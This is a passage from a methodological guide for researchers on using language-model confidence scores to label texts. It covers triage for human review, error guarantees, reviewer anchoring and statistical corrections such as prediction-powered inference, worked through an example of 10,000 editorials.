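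The same comparisons can also be used to fit a temperature. With 1,024 coded questions, this recovered on average over 98% of the improvement from ordinary temperature scaling. Plaud and colleagues assigned the answer letters at random for each question to guard against a bias toward one letter. Swapping the meanings of A and B changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral 7B and 20 for Llama.

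The main obstacle to using this method with proprietary models is getting the required settings. The service has to accept logit bias and a temperature of zero, which makes the model always pick the leading token, and the model has to answer without reasoning. OpenAI documents a logit bias setting that accepts values from -100 to 100, but it doesn't allow temperature changes during reasoning, which rules out GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. With GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, a scholar can turn reasoning off and request the log probabilities themselves, which are more informative. The method is therefore mainly useful with services that accept logit bias but withhold probabilities. Plaud and colleagues tested no such service, so a scholar should check her model's reference page and send a trial request.

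If the settings are available, repeated comparisons can recover the probability of a single item. Each comparison halves the range of possible log odds. If the range starts at -15 to 15, eight calls narrow it to a width of about 0.12, enough to tell a probability of 0.990 from one of 0.9999. For 10,000 editorials, that would take 80,000 one-word calls. Researchers have used the same technique to extract hidden information from models, so a provider may restrict it.

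### Choosing among the substitutes

| Method | Calls per item | Gold labels | Use for ranking | Use for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | To check and correct the scores | Varies by model, with many ties | Good for a few models, usually needs correction |
| Agreement among runs | 5 to 20 | To check and correct the scores | Useful, but coarse near 1 | After correction |
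| Semantic entropy | About 10, plus the grouping | To check the scores | Useful for free text | Not a probability until fitted |
| Disagreement among models | 1 per model | To find the accuracy at each level | Coarse | Only as an average for each level |
| Open-weight proxy | 1 to each model | To test whether it works at all | Depends on shared difficulties | After correction |
| Decision model | 1 | To check and correct the scores | Useful for its own labels on many tasks | Varies by task |
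| One-bit comparison | 1, on coded items only | Essential | None | For the whole set |
| Repeated comparisons | About 8 | To check and correct the scores | Useful | After correction |

Stated confidence is a sensible starting point for most labelling projects, because it costs almost nothing and the scholar can quickly check whether it works using the coded sample. The scholar can then run the same 500 editorials five times each, which takes 2,500 calls, and see whether measuring agreement between runs helps find errors that stated confidence missed. This second test is especially worthwhile if the model reasons before answering.

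### When to use an open-weight model instead

If neither score ranks the errors much better than chance, the scholar should consider giving up the proprietary model. An open-weight model would give her every token probability, though it would usually be less accurate. In the tests by Ibrahim and Zaki, Gemma 4 31B had a median macro-F1 of 61.1, compared with 66.9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of any model. She can use the coded sample to check whether better confidence scores make up for the lower accuracy.

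The smallest open-weight models are a poor choice even when they look well calibrated. A decision model with 0.6 billion parameters had a median ECE of 0.128, better than Jev's, but its scores were almost useless for ranking. It often chose the wrong label, with a median macro-F1 of 36.1, and its confidence was mostly near 0.5.

Training an open-weight model on the project's own labels can narrow the gap or close it. RoBERTa-large, trained for each task, still beat the best language model of 2026 without task-specific training on 9 of the 17 tasks with a published result. Brom found that Laya, an open-weight decision model, needed between 250 and 8,000 labelled cases in the domains where it matched Jev, and that in one domain it didn't match Jev with any number he tried. Five hundred coded editorials might be enough for a simple question about a bill, but the scholar can't test the model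 on any editorials used to train it.

Switching away from a proprietary model makes the most sense when the project depends on distinguishing small differences in confidence, when it will run for years, or when other researchers must be able to reproduce each score. A scholar who chose a proprietary model because it understands difficult texts much better should probably keep it and spend the effort on coding a larger sample.

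## Choosing which cases go to human review

Once every label has a confidence score, the scholar can decide which labels to accept and which to have a person check. This choice is called *triage*. One method weighs the harm of an error against the work of a review, which requires calibrated scores. Another sets a fixed amount of reading time and uses it to check the least confident labels, which only requires scores that rank the labels well.

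### The cost rule

Both rules come from early work on machines that read printed characters. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) proposed that such a machine minimise its expected loss or, for a given share of rejected characters, its error rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described how errors fall as rejections rise.

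For text labels, a rejection means that a person reads the text. Let $e$ be the chance that a label is wrong, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. Accepting the label costs $e \times C_{\text{error}}$ on average, and reviewing it costs $C_{\text{review}}$, so the scholar should review it when

$$e\,C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{review}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad e > \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

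She can quantify how much an error matters by deciding how many editorials she would read to remove one. If she would read up to ten, she should review every label with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, which means every label with a corrected score below 0.90.

The table applies this to the 10,000 editorials, using the error rates from the hand-coded sample. Costs are in reviews.

| Mean raw score | Editorials | Errors | Cost of reviewing the group | Cost of its errors if accepted |
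|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 440 | 1,000 | 4,400 |
| 0.80 | 1,500 | 540 | 1,500 | 5,400 |
| 0.96 | 2,500 | 500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 0.998 | 5,000 | 300 | 5,000 | 3,000 |

Reviewing is cheaper for the first three groups, and accepting is cheaper for the last. The total cost is 8,000, with 5,000 for reviews and 3,000 for the remaining errors. People have already coded 500 of the editorials, which would slightly reduce the reading. The decision doesn't depend on the exact error rates, because the sample puts the third group's rate between 14% and 28%, and even the low end is above the 10% threshold.

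A scholar who relied on the raw scores would choose differently. A score of 0.96 implies an error rate of 4%, so she would accept the third group without review. This would save 2,500 reviews but leave errors that cost 5,000, bringing her total to 10,500, which is more than the cost of reading the whole collection.

Calibrated scores also give an estimate of how many errors remain among the accepted cases. Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases rejected at each threshold, so if the probabilities are right, nobody has to check the accepted cases to find it. For the top group, the raw scores give an estimate of 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 errors, but there are about 300.

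*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For the editorials, that would mean one threshold for "Yes" and another for "No". Separate thresholds also help when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

### The budget rule

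A scholar who can't say how serious an error would be may still know that she has time to read 2,500 editorials. She should read the 2,500 whose labels have the lowest confidence scores. If she reviewed a label that was more likely to be right than one she accepted without review, swapping the two would catch more errors on average. Only the order of the scores matters, so overconfidence does no harm unless it changes the order.

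The 2,500 cases with the lowest scores belong to the first two groups, which contain 980 of the 1,780 errors. A random 2,500 cases would contain about 445 errors. Correcting the 980 errors raises accuracy from 82% to 92%, while correcting those in the random selection would raise it to 87%.

A scholar can also use the error rates to estimate what more reading would achieve. Reading the next 2,500 editorials would uncover 500 more errors, or one in every five editorials, and raise accuracy to 97%. The last 5,000 would yield only 300. If she stops after the first 2,500, she is acting as if finding an error were not worth reading five editorials. If she thinks it is worth that, she has a reason to ask for more time or money. Farr and colleagues likewise fixed the share of texts passed on at each step in their chain of models.

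### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers are not always right. If a reviewer's label has a chance $h$ of being wrong, a review lowers the chance of error only from $e$ to $h$, and the cost rule becomes

$$(e-h)\,C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{review}}$$

If an error still counts as much as ten reviews and $h$ is 5%, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. The third group has an error rate of 20%, so it still qualifies, but it would not if reviewers were wrong more than 10% of the time. Under the budget rule, reviewers with a 5% error rate would leave 125 errors among the 2,500 editorials they read, so accuracy would be just under 91% instead of 92%.

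The value of $h$ should come from the material under review, because texts that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. Reviewers who are wrong on 2% of all editorials could be wrong on 15% of those with the lowest scores.

### Setting a threshold with 20 coded cases

Plaut and colleagues tested a threshold on the same multiple-choice questions they had used to study calibration. A model scored one point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and lost one or two points for a wrong answer. For each model, the researchers drew 20 questions at random, found the threshold that scored best on them, and applied it to the rest. The table gives points per 100 questions.

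| Model | Penalty 1, no abstaining | Penalty 1, with threshold | Penalty 2, no abstaining | Penalty 2, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 | 38.8 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Falcon 7B | -41.9 | -1.1 | -112.9 | -2.7 |

The threshold never lowered a score, and it helped most when errors were heavily penalized. Falcon's improvement is the least impressive, because a model with a negative score can reach zero by never answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain is better evidence, because its score rose well above zero.

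If the probabilities had been calibrated, no coded questions would have been needed. When a wrong answer loses $c$ points, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.67 for a penalty of 2. The 20 questions were needed to find the raw score that matched this threshold for each model.

Twenty questions did almost as well as half of the full set, but ten did much worse. Even 20 is a small number for an accurate model, because few of the answers will be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo was right on about 87% of the questions, so a typical sample of 20 would contain two or three errors. A scholar with 500 coded editorials should use all of them, especially if one error is as bad as ten reviews, which is equivalent to a penalty of 9.

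### Guarantees about accepted labels

A threshold that meets a target on the coded sample may miss it on the rest of the collection. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, add a safety margin. If $k$ of the $n$ coded cases above a threshold are wrong, they calculate the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result:

$$R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge \delta\}$$

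Here $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ cases with a true error rate of $R$, and $\delta$ is the risk of failure that the user will tolerate, often 0.1. The search starts with a strict threshold and loosens it, stopping at the last threshold before $R^{+}$ exceeds the target.

In the top group of coded editorials, 15 of 250 labels are wrong, so the observed error rate is 6%, and $R^{+}$ is about 8.4%. If the target is at most 10%, the scholar can accept this group. She can't also accept the whole third group, because the two together have 40 errors in 375 cases, or 10.7%, even before adding a margin. A target of 5% rules out the top group as a whole. A stricter threshold might meet that target, but she would need at least 45 coded cases above it with no errors.

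Jung and colleagues tested the method on models that judged which of two summaries people would prefer. They set a target of 90% agreement with the human majority and repeated the test 1,000 times, each time with a different random sample of 500 coded cases.

| Method | Cases accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, accepting raw scores of 0.90 or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, lowest threshold that met the target in the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
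| Full method with safety margin | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Without a margin, the chosen threshold failed about half the time, since an observed error rate can easily be slightly lower than the true rate. The full method also uses several models in sequence and a different confidence score, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the margin. But the full method's success rate is close to the 90% that $\delta = 0.1$ is meant to guarantee.

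Scholars whose service returns token probabilities may find it useful to measure confidence by prompting the model several times, each time with a few examples labelled by a different person, and averaging each label's probability across the prompts. For GPT-4 Turbo judging chatbot answers, this method raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Scholars who try it should keep the editorials they use as examples out of the test sample.

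*Conformal risk control* is a related family of methods with a weaker guarantee. It keeps the error rate within the target on average over all the samples the scholar might have drawn, so the threshold from her own sample could still let through too many errors. In a simple version, she counts the errors she would accept, adds one, and divides by the sample size plus one. Accepting only the top group gives (15 + 1)/501, or 3.2%, and accepting the third group as well gives 8.2%. These are shares of the whole collection, so they estimate the error rate left after triage if reviewers correct every error in the cases they see.

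All these guarantees require the coded cases to be a random sample of the material the model will label. Jung and colleagues tested a fairly mild departure from this, using answers from one set of chatbots to choose the thresholds and answers from other chatbots to test them. The target was still met in more than 90% of runs. A change of language did more harm in Brom's tests.

The guarantee applies to the accepted labels as a whole, not to each editorial or newspaper. An error means a disagreement with the coders' gold labels, so the guarantee is no more reliable than those labels.

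### Errors among the accepted labels

Choosing the least confident labels for review misses errors the model made with high confidence. After the scholar has reviewed the 5,000 labels with the lowest scores, about 300 wrong labels remain in the most confident group, and their scores don't distinguish them from the 4,700 correct ones.

Scores based on repeated runs have the same weakness. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, had GPT-4 label texts for 27 social science tasks at least seven times each. They suggest reviewing every text on which the runs differed, about 15% of the total. Accuracy was 19.4 percentage points higher on texts that received the same label every time than on the rest. If those averages held for a single collection with the study's mean accuracy of 85.5%, reviewing the inconsistent 15% would catch only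 about a third of the errors.

The reviewed cases give little information about the accuracy of the accepted ones. If the scholar checks only the 2,500 labels with the lowest scores, she finds that 1,520 are right, an accuracy of 61%. With no information about the other 7,500, the model's accuracy on the whole collection could be anywhere from 15% to 90%. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive limits of this kind and recommend drawing a random sample within each confidence group. This gives a sound estimate of accuracy even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the scores are used only to group the cases.

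Their simulations also compared ways to divide the checks between groups. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of 8,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, and most of its stated confidence scores fell into one group. With 200 checks split equally between the groups, the estimate of its accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. Splitting the checks in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points. An audit should therefore include plenty of confident labels, even though most of them will be right.

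The 250 coded editorials in the top group provide a first audit. A fresh random sample of accepted labels is still worthwhile if the scholar used those 250 to choose the threshold, or if labelling took long enough for the service to change. Fifty checks are too few, because if 6% of the accepted labels are wrong, about one in 22 audits of that size will find no errors. With 200 checks and 12 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 3.5% to 10%.

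An audit can also show where errors are concentrated. In the earlier example, 12 of the top group's 15 errors came from its 40 regional editorials. At those rates, the 5,000 accepted labels include 800 regional ones with about 240 errors. Reviewing those 800 would be worthwhile and would leave only about 60 errors in the group.

A second model used to audit labels can have high accuracy without finding any errors. If 94% of the labels are right, a judge that accepts every label is 94% accurate. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of one model with another as its judge, and corrected for each judge's mistakes. This correction requires human labels to measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. Only six pairings would have needed fewer human labels than checking the answers directly, even under favourable assumptions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy,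 but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as direct checking for the same precision.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous texts

Labels can be doubtful for different reasons. One editorial might use a local nickname for the bill that the model doesn't recognise but an expert on the region can explain. Another might support the bill only if the legislature amends it. An expert can't settle that case until the codebook (the written rules for assigning labels) specifies whether conditional support counts as support.

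The best recent evidence on ambiguity comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. Thirteen models and the three authors, all doctoral students, labelled every text with the same codebooks.

The models tended to do worse on texts that people also found difficult. To show this, the researchers compared each model's answers with one student's, separately for texts on which the other two students agreed and texts on which they differed. They also measured disagreement among the 13 models by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. This is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the models differ, and it is at most 0.5.

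| | Texts on which people agreed | Texts that divided them |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreement with a student, more reliable tasks | 89% | 66% |
| Model agreement with a student, less reliable tasks | 81% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models, more reliable tasks | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Disagreement among models, less reliable tasks | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, people paid online for short tasks, who each labelled 20 texts. They disagreed with each other more on the texts where the models or the students also disagreed among themselves.

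Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a human coder disagree, the model should not automatically be counted as wrong. That seems right for texts on which careful readers disagree, but the study probably overstates how many such texts a well-run project would have. Its student coders had no training in the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, and the researchers wrote the codebooks from descriptions in the articles. Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, because they can make the same mistake, as they did on the peer-support task.

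This study used disagreement among models as its signal, and a single model's confidence may be a weaker sign of ambiguity. In the study by Jung and colleagues, people agreed with each other less on cases the method rejected (0.815) than on those it accepted (0.902). But Ibrahim and Zaki found that stated confidence was no lower on requests whose politeness divided human raters. The scholar therefore needs people to find out why a label is doubtful. Two trained coders can independently label a random sample of 200 editorials due for review and note anything they had to look up.

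| What the coders find | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| They agree with each other but not with the model | The model misread the text | Use the coders' label, and look for a pattern in such errors |
| They can't decide without outside knowledge | Missing background | Send similar cases to an expert |
| They disagree, and the codebook doesn't cover the case | An unclear rule | Revise the codebook |
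| They still disagree under the revised codebook | An ambiguous text | Record it as ambiguous |

Revising the codebook can settle many cases at once. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for judging whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, but two small ones, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

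Pangakis and colleagues found only modest gains when they revised codebooks for GPT-4. But they compared the new labels with the original human ones, so the revisions could not reduce disagreement among the human coders. Any revision means repeating the calibration, so it is best to settle the codebook before reviewing thousands of editorials.

### What reviewers should see

A reviewer who sees the model's label is likely to accept it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The workers read quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston and marked which themes each one contained. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form. Five people coded each quotation, and a theme counted if three of them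 chose it.

When people labelled the New York material without suggestions, their majority labels matched 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, they matched between 81% and 87%. Highlighting had the clearest effect on unanimity, with all five workers backing 38% of the suggested labels, compared with 8% when they saw no suggestions.

These changes would mislead anyone who used the reviewed labels to test the model. GPT-4's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, was 0.47 when measured against the independent labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The changes could also alter a research finding. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the independent coding, with four cases. After workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, it had 19 cases and tied for second most common.

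The suggestions didn't save time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each quotation without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers also felt more confident in their answers with the suggestions.

The workers were not specialists, and the task was subjective, so trained coders might resist the suggestions better. But a review queue contains the doubtful cases, where a plausible suggestion could have the most influence. If reviewers left half of the model's errors unchanged, reviewing the 2,500 cases with the lowest scores would correct 490 errors instead of 980, and accuracy would reach only 87%.

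Reviewers, like the coders of the gold labels, should work without seeing the model's label or score. Mixing the doubtful editorials with the audit sample keeps reviewers from assuming that the model was unsure about every text. If the scholar wants to use the model's answer to catch careless mistakes, she can reveal it after the reviewer has chosen a label, and save both the reviewer's original label and any revision.

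Review by crowd workers could make some labels worse, because crowd workers agreed with the students less than recent models did in the study by Nakamura and colleagues.

There is less evidence on fatigue. Pangakis and colleagues list it among the common problems of human coding, along with limited attention and changing ideas of what a category means, but they didn't test its effects. A queue of the hardest texts probably makes these problems worse. Short sessions and a random order are easy precautions. Giving reviewers about 30 of their early texts again near the end will show whether their judgements have changed.

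Having two people code every reviewed text is safer but may not be worth the extra work. Suppose two coders agree on 80% of the texts and a third person settles the rest. Each text then takes 2.2 readings on average instead of one. If avoiding an error is worth ten readings, the extra 1.2 are worthwhile only if they reduce the reviewers' error rate by more than 12 percentage points. For most of the queue, one trained reviewer is enough, provided the reviewer can mark texts as unsure and a second person codes those texts and a random sample of the others. All gold labels should have two coders, because a mistake in one label affects the correction for the whole collection.

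## Drawing conclusions from partly reviewed labels and reporting them

Scholars usually label texts to estimate something about a whole collection, such as the share of editorials that support a bill. Correcting the doubtful labels makes the data more accurate, but the estimate can still be biased, because the remaining errors among the confident labels may favor one category. A random hand-coded sample can remove this bias, and confidence scores can make the correction more precise.

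### Why reviewing only the doubtful cases leaves a bias

The model labels 62% of the 10,000 editorials "Yes". Of its 89 errors in the 500 hand-coded cases, 60 are false "Yes" labels and 29 are false "No" labels, so it overstates support. Suppose the low-confidence errors include both kinds, while the high-confidence errors are mostly false "Yes" labels on ironic editorials. The table shows the effect of reviewing more labels, starting with the least confident, if the sample's error rates hold for the whole collection and reviewers make no mistakes.

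| Editorials reviewed | False "Yes" labels left | False "No" labels left | Accuracy | Measured support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 580 | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 360 | 86.6% | 62.0% |
| 2,500 | 660 | 140 | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| 5,000 | 280 | 20 | 97.0% | 58.4% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 55.8% |

After 2,500 reviews, the scholar has corrected more than half of the errors, but measured support has fallen by only one point because most of the corrections cancel out. After 5,000 reviews, 97% of the labels are right, but the estimate is still 2.6 points too high.

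Partial review can make an accurate estimate worse. If the model makes equal numbers of errors in each direction, the errors cancel out and its raw share of "Yes" labels is correct. Correcting only the doubtful cases will then make measured support too high if those cases include most of the false "No" labels but few of the false "Yes" labels.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a working paper, documents one-sided errors in real data. Farahat used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, then compared the pay of the two groups. The jobs that the model labelled remote nearly always were, so the usual check of positive labels would have found nothing wrong. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those it missed paid about 8% more than those it found. It tended to miss a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and long postings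 tended to advertise better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap was about 9% instead of 15%. Labelling more postings would have narrowed the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

These results come from one dataset, but they support two precautions. The hand-coded sample has to include texts from both labels, because missed cases are among the texts labelled negative. Coders also shouldn't see the variable that the study will compare with the label. In Farahat's audit, a reader's judgements about remote status followed salary more closely when the reader could see it, although Farahat calls that evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

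### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

The 500 hand-coded editorials are a random sample, so they show how far the model's labels are off on average. The scholar adds that average difference to the model's overall figure:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(g_i - m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's label for editorial $i$ (1 for "Yes", 0 for "No"), $g_i$ is the gold label, $N$ is 10,000, and $S$ is the sample of $n = 500$. The difference $g_i - m_i$ is -1 for the 60 false "Yes" labels, 1 for the 29 false "No" labels and 0 for the other 411. The estimate is therefore

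$$0.62 + \frac{29-60}{500} = 0.62 - 0.062 = 0.558$$

Only the second term is uncertain, because the model has labelled every editorial. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{89/500 - 0.062^2}{500}} = 0.0187$$

or about 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 52.1% to 59.5%. If the scholar ignored the model and used only the 500 gold labels, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.558 \times 0.442/500}$, about 2.2 points. To match the corrected estimate by hand coding alone, she would have to code about 700 editorials.

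The same correction works within groups, but less precisely. In the earlier example of ironic regional editorials, a sample with 100 regional texts would correct measured support from 80% to the true 50%, with a standard error of 4.6 points.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general framework for such corrections, which also covers quantiles and regression coefficients. It makes no assumptions about the model that supplies the labels, so even a badly biased model does not bias the result. But a poor model can make the result less precise. If the model were right on only 70% of the editorials, with errors balanced in both directions, the standard error of the corrected estimate would be about 2.4 points, larger than with hand coding alone.

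*PPI++* (2023) guards against this by adapting the correction to the quality of the labels. It multiplies the model's label by a number $\lambda$ wherever the label appears in the formula. A $\lambda$ of 1 gives the plain correction, and a $\lambda$ of 0 ignores the model. The program uses the sample to find the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest standard error. For the editorials, that value is about 0.65, assuming the model also labelled 62% of the sample "Yes", and it lowers the standard error from 1.9 points to 1.7.

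The scholar can use the same calculations to plan how many gold labels to collect. To reach a standard error of 1.5 points, the scholar would need about 1,100 gold labels without the model, 770 with the plain correction and 650 with the tuned one. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for researchers who want a given chance of detecting an effect. It warns that researchers who treat model labels as gold labels when planning a study will make the sample too small.

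### Using confidence to choose which cases people code

A scholar may want to code more of the doubtful editorials, because more of them are wrong. She can do this without biasing the estimate if she selects cases at random, with a higher chance for the doubtful ones, and divides each correction by the chance of selection:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}(g_i - m_i)\right]$$

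Here $\pi_i$ is the chance that editorial $i$ enters the sample, and $r_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. If nobody codes an editorial, its bracket is the model's label. Suppose an editorial had a 5% chance of selection, the model labelled it "Yes" and the coders chose "No". Its bracket is 1 - 20, or -19, because the editorial stands for about 20 similar ones, most of which nobody coded. Although -19 makes no sense as a label for a single editorial, it is correct as part of an average.

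The method works because $r_i/\pi_i$ averages 1 over all the samples the scholar might have drawn, so the bracket averages $g_i$, the gold label. This argument fails if any editorial has no chance of being checked, because its $r_i$ is always 0 and the model's label stays in the estimate whether it is right or wrong. This happens to every editorial above a threshold if the scholar accepts all those labels without checking any.

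The estimate remains unbiased when some items have a very small chance of review, but it becomes erratic. If the confident editorials each had a 0.1% chance of review, a single error found among them would count as 1,000 errors and move the estimate by ten percentage points.

The formula also lets the scholar use labels from a completed review. Suppose she has reviewed all of the 5,000 least confident editorials, so each had a 100% chance of being reviewed. The original random sample includes 250 of the other 5,000, so each of those had a 5% chance. Among these 250, the coders found 14 false "Yes" labels and one false "No" label. The correction for this half is -13/250, or -5.2 points, which is -2.6 points for the whole collection. Measured support falls from 58.4% to 55.8%, with a standard error of about 0.7 points.

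If she had only wanted to estimate the share, though, it would have been better to code a random sample of 5,250 editorials, which would have given a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Reviewing mainly the doubtful cases makes more sense when the study also needs correct individual labels, for instance to name the newspapers that backed the bill.

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, turned this approach into a method called *confidence-driven inference*. The method makes each text's chance of selection proportional to the square root of the expected squared error in its label. For yes-or-no labels, this is the square root of the error rate. With 500 codings, the four groups of editorials, from least to most confident, would have selection chances of 8.5%, 7.7%, 5.7% and 3.1%. The standard error would be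 about 1.7 points instead of 1.9, so the scholar could reach the original precision with about 15% fewer codings. The gain is modest because even the most confident group contains enough errors to need many checks.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: labelling the politeness of online requests, the stance of headlines on global warming, and political bias in news articles. GPT-4o labelled each text and stated its confidence in response to a second prompt. As people coded texts in batches, a separate model learned to predict GPT-4o's errors from its stated confidence, and the program updated each text's chance of being selected for human coding. The confidence scores therefore have to be related to errors, but they don't have to be calibrated.

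The researchers estimated five quantities, such as the share of left-leaning articles and the effect of hedging words on perceived politeness. The table shows how much the model's labels added to 500 human annotations, as a percentage of those annotations. A gain of 30%, for example, means the estimate was as precise as one from 650 human annotations alone.

| Quantity | Gain with confidence-driven inference | Gain with equal chances and the plain correction |
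|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | -17% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 319% | -8% |
| Stance and affirming words | 103% | 14% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% |

For every quantity, the method matched the precision of 1,000 hand-coded texts with at least 25% fewer human annotations. Without correction, GPT-4o's labels were unreliable. Even on the stance task, where GPT-4o agreed with human coders the most of the three tasks, its labels reversed the direction of the relationship between affirming words and agreement.

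The comparison overstates what confidence contributed, because the new method also tuned $\lambda$ and the alternative did not. The researchers then added random noise to the confidence scores for the stance task. The gain shrank as the noise increased, but even the noisiest scores gave better results than the alternative. The researchers attribute this remaining gain to the tuning. Useful confidence scores therefore improve precision, but choosing $\lambda$ sensibly may matter as much.

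Knowing each text's chance of selection keeps the estimate free of bias in large samples, even if the confidence scores are meaningless. Tuning $\lambda$ keeps bad model labels from making the estimate less precise than it would be with the same human labels alone. Misleading confidence scores could still concentrate human coding on the wrong texts and give a larger error than coding at random, as Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every text, say half of what it would have in a simple random sample, limits that risk.

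### Regressions and full label probabilities

Scholars often want to relate labels to other variables, such as a newspaper's region or owner. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed *design-based supervised learning* for this purpose. They train a small statistical model on the gold labels to predict the human coders' label from the language model's label and other facts about the text. They then substitute this prediction for $m_i$ in the weighted formula and use the bracketed values as the outcome in an ordinary regression. Cross-validation keeps a text's own gold label from influencing its prediction.

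In their simulation, labels from a language model with 90% accuracy led to 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it much more often. The researchers also tested the method on 18 real datasets, including one in which a model had to identify misinformation. The model's accuracy was 78%, and the share it reported was wrong by 9 percentage points on average. With 100 gold labels, the method removed that bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the gold labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the method barely improved on the gold labels alone, with a typical error of 4.9 points compared with 5.0.

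This protection comes from the design of the sample. The scholar has to know each text's chance of selection and have the whole collection available when she draws the sample, so gold labels from another newspaper archive would not provide this protection.

Most studies that use these methods reduce each answer to a single label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tests whether keeping the probability of every label gives better regressions. Wang and Li had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B label news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. The models wrote out a probability for each category, so the study used stated probabilities rather than token probabilities. The single label came from the same reply, so any difference in the results came from the extra information in the probabilities.

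The probabilities did better than the single labels in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset without human correction, but in all nine with it. They reduced the typical error of the regression coefficients by 3% to 21% with the plain correction and by 0.6% to 4% with the method of Egami and colleagues. The gain with their method was equivalent to coding about 6% to 12% fewer news sentences or protest reports at the smaller budgets. For online comments, the saving ranged from almost nothing for Luna to 6% for Sonnet 5. When Wang and Li simulated probabilities that carried no information beyond the label, the probabilities and the labels gave identical results with the learned correction.

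Their results also confirm the warning in *PPI++*. On the online comments, using single labels with the plain correction gave larger errors than hand coding alone for all three models, whereas the method of Egami and colleagues gave smaller errors.

For the editorials, the scholar can replace each "Yes" or "No" in the correction formula with the recalibrated probability that the editorial supports the bill. This would lower the standard error from 1.9 points to about 1.6. The probabilities should come from cross-validation, because the same 500 gold labels are used to recalibrate them and to correct the average. Even if the probabilities were badly calibrated, the random sample would still correct the average, but the estimate would be less precise.

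None of these methods can correct mistakes in the gold labels. For texts with no single right label, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range for the result and treating disagreement among models as a sign of ambiguity.

### What to report

To judge a study like this, readers need to know how the scores were produced and which labels people checked. The middle column shows how the scholar might fill in each item for the editorials.

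| Item | Example | Reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | Full model identifier, 2 to 4 November 2026 | An update can change what a score means |
| Settings | Reasoning off, temperature 1, 20 alternatives | Reasoning changes what the label's probability measures |
| Prompt | Full text, including the order of the labels | New wording can change both labels and scores |
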